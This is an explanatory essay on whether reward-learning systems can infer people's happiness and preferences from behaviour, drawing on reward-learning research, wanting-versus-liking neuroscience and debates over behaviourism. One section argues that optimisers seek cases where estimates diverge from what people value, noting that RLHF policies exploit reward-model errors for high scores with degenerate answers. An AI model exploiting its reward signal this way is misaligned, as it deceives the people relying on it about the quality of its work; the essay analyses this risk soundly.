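# Inferring Happiness from Behaviour, and What It Means for AI Systems That Learn What People Value

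## What a reward-learning system sees and what it tries to infer

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what people want from data about them. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. A navigation service can estimate which roads drivers prefer from the trips they have taken, and a chatbot developer can estimate which answers people like from the answers they pick. The data record what people do and say, but the designers are usually trying to learn what those people feel, believe or want. Philosophers and psychologists worried about this kind of inference long before computers existed. Reward learning makes the worry practical because a machine acts on the answer, sometimes for millions of people at once.

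### Mental states and the evidence for them

A mental state is a condition of a person's mind, such as a feeling, a belief or a desire. People often have a kind of access to their own mental states that nobody else has. A patient with a toothache feels the pain without having to infer it, while the dentist has to infer it from what the patient says and when the patient flinches. This access is imperfect, since people can fail to notice some of their own wishes.

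Behaviour means all the actions, choices, expressions and words that an outside observer can record, including statements such as "I am happy". A pulse or a brain scan is just as observable, but it is not something a person does, so this report calls these bodily and brain signals instead.

An observer who wants to know whether someone is happy can draw on five kinds of evidence:

- expressions, meaning the face, the voice and the way someone holds their body;
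- bodily and brain signals, such as heart rate or blood flow in the cortex;
- self-reports, which run from a remark over dinner to a mark on a ten-point scale;
- choices, such as which job someone takes or which song they skip;
- feedback given to a system, such as a star rating or a pick between two chatbot answers.

Feedback overlaps with self-reports and choices, but it has its own entry because people usually know that a machine or a company will use it, which can change the feedback they give. "Happy" can mean several things, from a passing pleasure to contentment with one's life, and an item on the list may be good evidence for one of these but not for another.

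### Reward functions and policies

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, which a learning system tries to make as large as possible over time. Chess has an easy one, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. A policy is the rule that says what an agent does in each situation. In reinforcement learning a program improves its policy by trial and error, so as to raise the expected value of

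r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

For most everyday tasks, nobody knows what r should be. Rawat and Rust repeat an example from the early literature on the problem: no theory of reinforcement learning specifies which reward function would get a robot to scramble an egg. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed having one component learn from the user's feedback what to achieve, and another learn how to achieve it. Reward learning handles the first part by estimating a reward function from human data instead of having someone write it by hand. It has three main forms, which differ in what the person is doing while the machine collects data.

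### Learning from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, uses a person's actions to infer the reward function they seem to pursue. The data are a log of situations, actions and what happened next. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the reward never appears in the log. Inferring it therefore requires an assumption about how the person's actions relate to the reward. The usual one, given in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), is that people act to maximise some reward.

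The largest published use of reward learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. A learned reward function has an advantage over plain imitation here because it can also rank routes nobody in the data took.

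### Learning from what people say they prefer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on a reward model fitted to people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the standard recipe for chatbots. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers, and they fit a reward model r so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

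1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly under r, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Rawat says that r approximates the preferences people expressed and is not the true reward, which nobody observes.

### Learning from reactions nobody meant as feedback

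People also frown at robot vacuum cleaners and swear at automatic doors, without meaning to teach them anything. Researchers would like to use such reactions because giving them takes no effort. *Learning via social awareness* (2018) used viewers' facial reactions to improve a neural network that draws sketches. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of how much facial reactions reveal. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay rose and fell with the taxi's score. The experimenters told them only that the cameras were recording their reactions for research.

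Six of the researchers then watched the recordings with the three kinds of object disguised, and tried to rank the objects by reward from the observers' faces alone. On a scale where guessing averages 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, they averaged 0.21. Five of the six beat guessing, but only one, who scored 0.57, did so by a statistically convincing margin. So the faces carried information about the reward, but little of it was easy to extract, partly because a smile, as Cui and colleagues remark, can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. A neural network they trained on the facial data could also rank the rewards and use live reactions to improve the taxi's driving.

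Brain signals can be used in the same way. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 people to watch or control a robot arm and two simple video games while wearing a headband that measures blood flow in the front of the brain. They used classifiers to estimate from those signals how well the agent was performing. The average F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 67 percent with two performance levels and 46 percent with more than two. The labels described the agent's performance rather than the participants' feelings, and the study would have needed separate evidence of those feelings to check any prediction of them.

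With chatbots, unintended feedback often comes in the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for only YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint is feedback on the answer, whether or not the user thinks of it as training data. However, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two collections of real conversations and found that training on its content helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

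### The Boltzmann choice rule

All three forms need a formula that links what a person values to what the person does. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, and dividing by the sum over all the options turns these quantities into probabilities. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come close to always choosing the best option.

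Suppose someone can walk home along the river, which is worth 2 to them, or along the main road, which is worth 1. With β = 1, the river path gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and the road e¹ ≈ 2.72, so they take the river path on 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 73 percent of evenings. With β = 3, they take it on 95 percent. A learner works backwards from the person's choices to what each route is worth to them. Suppose it assumes β = 1 and starts by giving equal probability to the river path being worth 1 more than the road and the road being worth 1 more than the river path. After it sees one walk by the river, the probability that the river path is worth more rises to 73 percent, and after a second it rises to 88 percent.

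Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how many kinds of human behaviour fit this rule. With two options and β = 1, the rule gives the Bradley–Terry formula. A demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have demonstrated. Switching off a robot is a choice between that and letting it carry on, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. A row of shoes by the door is also evidence, because someone made the effort to line them up. The learner has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

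The formula also doesn't determine what is going on in the walker's head. Only the product of β and the difference in reward affects the percentages, so 73 percent fits a person who cares a little and chooses fairly reliably, or one who cares twice as much and chooses half as reliably. Jeon and colleagues treat β as a measure of how rational the person is, which makes the evenings on the main road lapses. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person always takes the best option but has reasons the observer cannot see, such as an errand at the chemist's. A navigation app that treated those evenings as lapses would send the walker to the river every night, but if the walker had errands to run, the app ought to leave them alone.

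### Evidence, uniqueness and identity

Arguments about behaviour and happiness tend to slide between three claims that need separate treatment.

One claim is that behaviour is evidence of a mental state. It takes little for this to be true. A smile is evidence of happiness if happy people smile more often than unhappy people in the same circumstances, even if many smiles are merely polite.

A much stronger claim is that only one mental state is compatible with the complete record of behaviour. Statisticians would call such a state identifiable, meaning that enough data, together with the stated assumptions, leave a single candidate. Identifiability depends heavily on those assumptions. For example, a learner told that the walker's β is exactly 1 can rule out one of the two explanations of the 73 percent.

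Philosophical behaviourists claim that mental states consist entirely of behaviour. On this view, being happy is just being disposed to act, speak and smile in certain ways.

One can accept uniqueness and reject behaviourism, because behaviour could determine how happy someone is without being happiness, just as the height of a column of mercury can fix the temperature without being the temperature. One can also accept behaviourism without expecting a unique answer from any actual log, because a disposition covers what the person would do in situations that never arose. Someone who rejects both views can still reasonably bet that a person sobbing on a bench is unhappy.

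### An argument against learning values from observation alone

With these distinctions in hand, the case for worrying about reward learning runs as follows.

1. What matters to people lies at least partly in their mental states.
2. A learner has only observable data.
3. The same observable data fit different mental states.
4. A system that optimises its estimate of a mental state will seek out cases where the estimate and the state come apart.

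So reward learning from observation can pursue the wrong thing, even with unlimited data.

Premise 3 justifies the words "even with unlimited data", because collecting more data reduces ordinary estimation error but can't resolve an ambiguity that remains in the complete record. Under premise 4, the system's own search makes a possible error likely to show up. The conclusion is worded with "can" because some systems may avoid the error through luck or better built-in assumptions.

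Premise 1 implies that two people with the same outward lives can differ in how well things are going for them, because one is content and the other only behaves that way. The words "at least partly" allow for health or freedom to matter as well. A behaviourist would reject the premise, because on that view two people whose dispositions match cannot differ in this way. So would anyone who thinks that a good life consists wholly of things other people can check. Those who think that people do well when they get what they want can accept the premise, provided that wanting something is more than a tendency to choose it.

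Premise 2 requires that no instrument can detect a mental state without inference. Better sensors do not obviously refute it, since they still have to be calibrated against something. Cui and colleagues knew the right answer in their taxi experiment only because they had set the observers' pay themselves. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) builds this restriction into its notation, with one symbol for the user's true preference, which the data never contain, and another for the proxy they do contain, such as copying or sharing an answer. Its model also treats copying as the joint result of liking the answer and bothering to act, so the absence of a copy need not mean dislike. Premise 2 concerns only the data, so designers can still supply assumptions. Whether those assumptions can make up for what the data lack is one of the main points in dispute.

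Any finite sample fits many hypotheses, so premise 3 can easily be true in a harmless way. The argument needs the ambiguity to remain in the complete record and to concern something the system will act on. Rawat and Rust describe a harmful case, in which sets of reward functions produce identical behaviour in one environment but different behaviour once the environment changes. But *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* notes that some quantities are the same under every reward function that fits the choices, so the ambiguity does not affect a system that needs only those quantities. Leike and colleagues' programme depends on the premise failing in practice. It assumes that a learner can infer a user's intentions accurately enough, on the grounds that most humans can do this with one another.

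"Seek out" in premise 4 does not imply that the machine intends anything. A search for the action with the highest estimate will find both good actions and actions whose estimates are too high. Rawat's survey gives a small demonstration with prices instead of feelings. A program learned to price perishable stock from a log of 500 selling seasons, each with 20 pricing periods. It always chose the price with the highest estimated value, even if that price rarely appeared in the log. It earned 25 percent of the best possible return, while a program that copied the logged prices earned 97 percent. For the premise to hold for happiness, some actions available to the system would have to increase the signs of happiness without increasing happiness itself, and the search would have to be strong enough to find them before it finds real improvements. Developers penalize drifting in RLHF because they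 expect something similar. Rawat writes that without the penalty, the policy exploits the reward model's errors and gets high scores with degenerate answers.

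## Happiness as feeling, as satisfaction with life, and as getting what one wants

A system has gone wrong if it increases the signs of happiness without increasing happiness itself. What it failed to increase depends on what happiness is, and people use the word for at least three things.

- Felt happiness is how pleasant a person's experience is at a given time. It belongs to a moment, so a figure for a whole week needs a rule for adding the moments up.
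- Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of how well their life is going as a whole. The person makes it at one moment, but it covers years, and it can rest on standards that have little to do with pleasure.
- Preference satisfaction is getting what one wants. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, and it counts as satisfied if the higher-ranked outcome comes about. The ranking is a mental state. Whether the outcome comes about is a fact about the world, and the person may never learn it.

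An invented case shows how far these can come apart. Ines, a mountaineer, has three weeks' leave and wants above all to stand on the summit of a certain mountain. The mountain has two tops, and in fog she cannot tell which one she is on. Her leave could go in three ways:

| | Average pleasantness of the three weeks (−5 to 5) | Her rating of her life afterwards (0 to 10) | Does she stand on the summit? |
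|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to the beach | 3 | 6 | No |
| She climbs the lower top and thinks it is the summit | −2 | 9 | No |
| She climbs the summit and thinks it is the lower top | −2 | 5 | Yes |

A guide who cared only about Ines's felt happiness would send her to the beach, and one who cared only about her life satisfaction would stop at the lower peak and congratulate her. Only a guide who cared about her preference would take her on to the real summit, and he would have done his job even if she came home disappointed. Readers who feel that a success she never hears about does her no good are adding a condition about her mind to the idea of getting what one wants.

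### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists make a similar distinction between two meanings of "utility". In 1789, Jeremy Bentham used the word to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it to mean the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the first experienced utility and the second decision utility.

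Kahneman and his co-authors identify two standard arguments for ignoring experienced utility. The first is that nobody can observe or measure it. The second is that doing so is unnecessary, because rational people who want pleasure will already choose whatever gives them the most. In reply to the first argument, Kahneman and his co-authors point out that the loudness of a noise is just as subjective as pain, yet psychologists routinely measure loudness. Psychologists can do this because reported loudness rises with physical intensity in a similar way in different people.

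They argue against the claim that choices are enough by describing a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and snatches his hand away, so the shock evidently hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten it and is indifferent between the toasters again. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

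Ordinary memory can have a milder version of the same effect. Kahneman and colleagues report a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the moments just before it. The patients given the extra minute rated the procedure as less bad, even though they had endured more discomfort. In related experiments, people choosing which episode to repeat generally picked the one they remembered more favourably, and some exposed themselves to pain they could have avoided. People also make mistakes when they forecast how they will feel. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, trace part of the error to people underestimating how far they will get used to new circumstances.

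So choices don't always maximise pleasure, even for people with normal memories. But not every gap between the two utilities is a mistake. The man with the toasters would avoid the shock if he remembered it, whereas Ines knows the climb will be miserable and goes anyway. Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that pleasure is all that matters, and they apply their theory only where someone has separately judged that experience is the right standard. A log of choices can look the same whether or not the gap is a mistake, as it did for the walker whose evenings on the main road could have been either lapses or errands.

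### Wanting and liking

The toaster case depends on a failure of memory. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued for a deeper separation between "liking" and "wanting" within the brain's response to reward. They use "liking" for the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives and "wanting" for the pull that makes an animal go after it.

Most experiments can't distinguish liking from wanting. Researchers usually measured how rewarding something was by whether an animal chose it, how much it consumed or how hard it worked for it. Berridge and Robinson (1998) point out in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that inferring liking from these measures assumes that animals always like things as much as they want them. Berridge and Robinson therefore measured rats' reactions to tastes instead. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically when they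 taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. An experimenter can drip the liquid straight into a rat's mouth and count these reactions, even if the rat never eats by choice.

The popular theory at the time was that the brain chemical dopamine produces pleasure. Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy the nerve fibres that carry dopamine to two areas involved in reward. In some rats this removed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine there. Rats with such damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve next to a pile of food unless someone feeds them artificially. If dopamine produced pleasure, the rats should have stopped enjoying sugar. But their reactions to sugar and quinine resembled those of healthy rats.

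The reactions could still have been brainstem reflexes, disconnected from any pleasure produced elsewhere in the brain. Two further experiments tested this. In one, the researchers paired a pleasant new taste with a drug that makes rats ill, to see whether the damaged rats would learn to dislike the taste. This kind of learning requires the forebrain. In the other, they gave the rats diazepam, which makes food more palatable to normal rats. The damaged rats learned the dislike and responded to diazepam much as healthy rats did.

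The opposite manipulation supports the same conclusion. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their nerve cells by 70 percent. They left the start of a runway sooner than normal mice, paused less and headed more directly for a sweet reward at the end. When they tasted sugar, they showed no more signs of liking it than normal mice did.

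The evidence from humans is less consistent. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo, then had them squeeze a handgrip to earn chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. Volunteers on the dopamine blocker squeezed less hard for the milk (an average effort of 75, against 80 on placebo) but said they liked it just as much, which fits the theory. But they also said they wanted it just as much, and the opioid blocker reduced effort for milk too. In another trial, *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, the opioid blocker reduced wanting and the dopamine blocker had no robust effect. The human results give some support to separating wanting from liking, but less to the idea that dopamine alone is responsible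 for wanting.

Wanting and liking normally occur together, even if they can separate. In Rolls's theory of motivation, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, this is because it is efficient for genes to specify a goal once and have that specification produce both the effort to reach the goal and the emotion felt on reaching it. The clearest separations described above come from poisoned rats and mutant mice. Outside the laboratory, the main candidate for such a separation is addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that repeated drug use makes the wanting system of vulnerable people more reactive for months or years, so that they want the drug more but like it no better, or even less.

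Wanting and liking correspond roughly to decision utility and experienced utility. The tongue movements used to measure liking in rats are themselves behaviour, and Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means a brain process that can occur with or without a conscious feeling. Even if a rat's tongue movements show "liking", it therefore takes a further inference to conclude that the rat feels happy.

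### Happiness as doing better than expected

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that an agent's happiness is not the reward it receives at each step. Adding the same constant to every reward in a task that never ends raises the value of every course of action by the same amount, so the best one is still best by the same margin. If happiness were reward, a big enough constant would make an unhappy agent very happy, although nothing about its task had changed.

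They define the agent's happiness at time t as

rₜ + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h)

Here h is the agent's history before the step, and h′ is that history with the new step added. V̂ is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward still to come. V̂(h) is what the agent was expecting, and the other two terms are what it got plus what it expects now. The agent is happy if the result is positive and unhappy if it is negative. In many standard tasks, the result is the temporal difference error, which learning programs use to correct their estimates.

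A constant added to every reward cancels out once the agent's value estimates have adjusted to it. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of the future by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The reward then rises by 1 and γV̂(h′) by 9, but V̂(h), which is subtracted, rises by 10. Until the estimates adjust, the agent counts as happier.

Daswani and Leike split the formula into two parts:

(rₜ − E[rₜ]) + γ(V̂(h′) − E[V̂(h′)])

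E stands for what the agent expected before the step. They call the difference in immediate reward "payout" and the change in the outlook "good news". In their example, Mary expects to pay for drinks on a budget airline, but an attendant gives her one free. As she drinks it, she hears over the intercom that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that Mary is unhappy overall. If she had already expected a crash, the announcement would have changed little and, according to the formula, she would be happy about the drink.

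Most people would hesitate to call that second Mary happy. The formula measures how events compare with expectations, so someone in a falling aeroplane can score well if she expects the worst. Under the same formula, an agent with a perfectly accurate picture of its world has an expected happiness of zero, however good or bad that world is. Daswani and Leike connect this with the "hedonic treadmill", the idea that people drift back to their usual level of happiness after a lottery win or an accident. They concede that the definition does not explain why some people's usual level is higher than others'.

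The formula also leaves out consciousness, which Daswani and Leike deliberately set aside, so it applies equally to an agent that feels nothing. Nor can we use it to compare the happiness of two agents, because doubling all of an agent's rewards eventually doubles its happiness score. Daswani and Leike tested the formula on data from a smartphone gambling game in which 18,420 players rated their happiness every two or three rounds. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a simple sum of past rewards that gave recent ones more weight. They call the result inconclusive because expected rewards in the game were close to zero, so the two models made much the same predictions.

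Daswani and Leike equate reward with pleasure, which is close to felt happiness. If every moment of someone's life became slightly more pleasant, they might make exactly the same choices and still be better off. Someone who cares about felt happiness can therefore accept that the constant makes no difference to the task but deny that it makes no difference to the agent. On that reading, the argument from the constant shows that choices can't reveal how pleasant a life is overall.

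Their own definition has a similar problem. Suppose two agents have the same estimates of the future, except that one agent's are all 10 too low. With γ = 0.9, this pessimist's happiness loses 9 through γV̂(h′) and gains 10 through V̂(h), so it is happier by 1 at every step until it corrects its estimates. Subtracting 10 from every estimate doesn't change the ranking of actions, so the two agents act the same way and nobody could tell from their actions which one is happier. This is an exact instance of the claim that the same observable data fit different mental states.

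### Learning preferences instead of happiness

A designer of reward-learning systems could reply that this is irrelevant, because the system is supposed to learn what people prefer. In RLHF, for instance, people say which of two answers they prefer, not whether the answer made them happy.

Much of this reply is right. Ines doesn't want to spend her leave on the beach, and a system that sent her there for the sake of her feelings would be serving a goal she had rejected. People also care about things they will never experience, such as what happens to their grandchildren after they die. A system that aims to satisfy preferences can take these concerns into account, and it lets each person decide how much pleasure matters to them. A person's choice between two answers is also more direct evidence of how they rank them than a smile is of how they feel.

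But "preference" can mean different things. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, criticises the standard concept in economics and decision theory, which treats a preference as a black box that takes in the state of the person and the world and outputs a choice. He argues that this is too simple to define human values. It doesn't handle conflicts within a person well, as when a drug addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. He also cites a task in which children point to either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five even though they understand the rule. Their choices seem to show a preference for fewer treats, which Sotala presumes they would dispute.

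He also objects that the black box doesn't distinguish things people both want and like from things they only want, and doesn't model how values change or extend to new situations. For example, American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court had to decide whether that control was still worth protecting. To do so, they needed to know why landowners had cared about the space above them, and a record showing only that people preferred unlimited ownership would not have helped.

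Sotala proposes that human values are concepts people have come to associate with reward, and that the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept at least partly encodes how much they value it. A learner would map those feelings to predict how someone would rank new outcomes. He builds on liking rather than wanting because wanting without liking looks more like compulsion, but he describes this as a preliminary conjecture. By his own account, the framework is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. The learner would also have to know what people feel, which is the problem the designer was hoping to avoid.

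A better option for the designer is to stop treating the mind as a black box and define a preference as the ranking a person would endorse if they understood the options and weren't making a slip. On this definition, the children prefer more treats, and the man with amnesia prefers the toaster that doesn't shock him. Both results are sensible, but neither can be read directly from the choices. A learner that relied only on what the man does each morning would infer that he doesn't mind electric shocks. To avoid that error, it needs information about what he remembers, and memory is also a mental state.

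The designer therefore faces a trade-off in defining preference. If a person's preferences are whatever they choose, they can be observed, but they include mistaken choices, and no one can ever be said to have chosen against their own preference. A ranking in the person's mind is a much better target, but it is as hidden as a feeling.

Asking people doesn't always settle what they prefer. Robinson and Berridge recount a study in which cocaine users pressed one of two buttons for an injection. One day the choice was between salt water and a dose of cocaine too weak to produce pleasure or any detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were sampling them equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more. Berridge distinguishes this kind of pull, which cues can trigger without the person's awareness, from the considered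 wanting that goes with having a goal. Either could be taken for the person's preference. A system that learned from the presses would supply cocaine, even though the users' answers indicated no preference between the buttons.

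## Whether feelings are more than behaviour, and how others can know them

The cocaine users' presses pointed to one preference and their answers to another. A logical behaviourist would distrust the question of which matched what they really wanted, because on that view wanting is just the whole pattern of what the users do and would do, with no separate want behind it. The behaviourist would say the same of happiness, so a system that knew the whole pattern would have nothing left to infer.

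### The case for logical behaviourism

Logical behaviourism is a claim about what words for mental states mean. In "Psychology in Physical Language", an essay of 1932–33 reprinted in the anthology *Logical Positivism*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that one can translate every sentence of psychology into a sentence about physical occurrences. For example, "Mr. A is now excited" says that A's body, and especially his nervous system, is in a physical state in which his pulse and breathing are fast and certain stimuli would make them faster still. He would also move about in agitation and answer questions vehemently and badly.

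Carnap compared this with the sentence "This wooden support is very firm". Nobody supposes that a firm support contains a hidden firmness in addition to the structure that lets it carry a load. Carnap thought it just as pointless to suppose a hidden excitement behind the pulse and the agitated movements.

His argument rested on a theory of meaning in which a sentence's content consists of the observations one can deduce from it, so two sentences with the same observable consequences mean the same thing. One of his examples of a psychological sentence is "Yesterday morning B was happy". On his theory, nobody can meaningfully claim that B might have shown every sign of happiness, and passed every further test, without being happy, because no observation would distinguish that case from B's being happy.

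Carl Hempel made a similar claim about translation in 1949. In the same year the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle published *The Concept of Mind*. Place (1999) treats the book as the source of Ryle's behaviourism, although Ryle usually refused the label. Later versions of behaviourism put more weight on what people do and say than on their pulses. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Brad, who is jealous. According to the behaviourist, this means only that Brad is acting in a characteristically jealous way, or would if provoked.

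The best argument for the view concerns how people learn words for feelings. A parent can teach a child "red" by pointing at a red cup, but cannot teach "pain" by holding up a sample pain for the child to compare with her own, and so has to wait until she grazes her knee and cries. Other people also correct her use of the word based on what they can see, for instance when she claims to be in agony while happily eating a biscuit. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that if "pain" named something only the speaker could inspect, whatever seemed to her the right use of the word would be right, so there would be no such thing as using it correctly. Since people evidently do use it correctly, it is easy to conclude that the word stands for the publicly observable things that govern its use.

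Hilary Putnam (1965) accepts that people learn the word this way but rejects the last step. In *Brains and Behavior*, he compares pain with polio. Doctors learned to recognise polio by its symptoms before they knew about the virus. After its discovery, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. If "polio" had meant the symptoms, those doctors would have contradicted themselves. It makes more sense to say that the word always meant the disease that normally causes the symptoms. "Pain" could likewise mean the feeling that normally causes wincing and crying, even though children learn the word from the wincing and crying. Perhaps nobody could have invented the word in a world where nobody winced, but it doesn't follow that nobody there could be in pain.

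The comparison also fits the way people explain one another's actions. When they say that Brad read his partner's messages because he was jealous, they treat his jealousy as the cause. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most telling objection to behaviourism is that it cannot allow mental states to cause behaviour in this way.

### Super-Spartans and X-worlders

Putnam's disease comparison shows how feelings could be something other than behaviour. To show that they are, he describes two imaginary communities.

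1. If logical behaviourism is true, then "she is in pain" implies some statement about behaviour simply because of what the words mean, even if it is only a statement about what people in pain normally do.
2. There could be people who feel pain, and dislike it, but suppress every involuntary sign of it.
3. There could be people who suppress all talk of pain as well.
4. Among people of this last kind, being in pain does not normally lead to any pain behaviour at all.

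So "she is in pain" does not imply any statement about behaviour, and logical behaviourism is false.

Putnam deliberately keeps premise 1 weak because by 1965 hardly anyone still believed in Carnap's complete translations. He attacks the more modest idea that the meaning of "pain" guarantees at least some link with behaviour. The lecture notes *Some objections to behaviorism* explain that if mental states just are patterns of behaviour, the link between mental states and behaviour ought to be necessary.

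The people in premise 2 are the super-Spartans, who have trained themselves for years, on principle, not to wince, scream, sweat or clench their fists. They sometimes mention in a pleasant voice that they are in agony, and they admit that hiding it takes a great effort of will. A behaviourist might point out that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born fully educated, with the adults' principles already in place. He then imagines that one adult gives up those principles and starts to wince like anyone else, while reporting that his pains are no worse than before. If attributing pain to these people made sense only because some of them cried or winced, then whether it made sense to say that any of them felt pain would depend on this one man having lived, which Putnam finds absurd.

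Premise 3 introduces the X-worlders, who pretend not to know what pain is. An X-worlder in pain may say nothing while thinking that he will scream if it goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family.

Since nobody could tell an X-worlder from someone who really feels no pain, a behaviourist may call the story untestable and therefore empty. Putnam replies that the two are indistinguishable only in their outward behaviour, so examining their brains could still reveal a difference. He imagines scientists discovering waves from human brains and finding a simple way to decode them into people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned an X-worlder's waves into coherent English complaints about pain, chance could not plausibly explain it. This evidence would be indirect, but astronomers also rely on indirect evidence when they infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight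 that the sun contains cadmium. Putnam allows that further discoveries could overturn the inference, for example if X-worlders turned out to think with something other than their brains.

So the argument supports a gap between feelings and behaviour, but it does not imply that feelings are undetectable. Putnam expects a complete record of behaviour and brain activity to settle, for all practical purposes, how a person feels. Someone who thinks that even such a record would not settle it needs a further argument.

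### What a behaviourist can say in reply

Hocutt, in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, rejects premise 1. He says that, with few exceptions, behaviourists never claimed that everyone in pain must behave in the same obvious way. They claimed only that a change in someone's state of mind changes their dispositions to behave, in some way that others could discover. A super-Spartan doesn't have to groan, as long as he behaves differently when he is in pain. The super-Spartans easily meet this condition, because they tell people when they are in pain.

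The X-worlders are harder to accommodate. Stout, in *Behaviourism*, observes that a disposition can exist without being displayed. A sugar cube wrapped in cellophane is still soluble, although it will not dissolve in water. An X-worlder has a reason to hide his pain, and he would scream if that reason went away. On Stout's version of behaviourism, that is enough for him to count as being in pain.

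Stout also considers someone who would not express pain in any circumstances. He suggests that such a person could not be in unbearable pain, because "unbearable" means that one cannot put up with the pain quietly. And if pain is a state that becomes unbearable when extreme, this person may not feel pain at all. This argument seems too hasty, because "unbearable" can describe how a pain feels as well as what the sufferer does about it. Putnam's X-worlder, for example, calls his pain intolerable and then tolerates it in silence.

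Stout takes seriously a less fanciful case, in which a patient wakes during an operation but cannot move because the anaesthetist has given her a paralysing drug. Another drug then erases her memory of it. Paralysis removes only some symptoms of pain and forgetting removes only others, so it would be odd if the two together removed the pain. Stout replies that the patient is still disposed to scream, in the sense that she would scream if she could. He leaves open a harder case from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who imagined creatures called Weather Watchers. They grow roots as they age, until they are incapable of any behaviour, but they still have feelings about the weather.

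These replies make behaviourism difficult to refute, but they weaken its best argument. A child can learn "pain" from other people's reactions because those reactions are usually visible. Nobody can use a scream to teach or check a word if pride, paralysis and forgetting prevent the scream. Hocutt's condition also requires only that someone *could* discover the difference. If a chatbot's users include a few X-worlders, their logs will look the same whether or not they are in pain, even if behaviourism is true.

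### Why no action belongs to a single mental state

The behaviourist faces another difficulty in appealing to what an X-worlder would do if he stopped wanting to hide his pain. Wanting is also a mental state, so the behaviourist has explained pain in terms of behaviour and a desire, and must still explain the desire.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both raised this objection, known as the holism objection, in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* illustrates it with a dental appointment. A behaviourist might say that believing one has an appointment at two consists partly in turning up at two. But people turn up only if they also want to be there on time, and someone with the same belief who dreads dentists may stay home. The belief therefore can't be translated into behaviour without mentioning the desire, which in turn can't be translated without mentioning beliefs.

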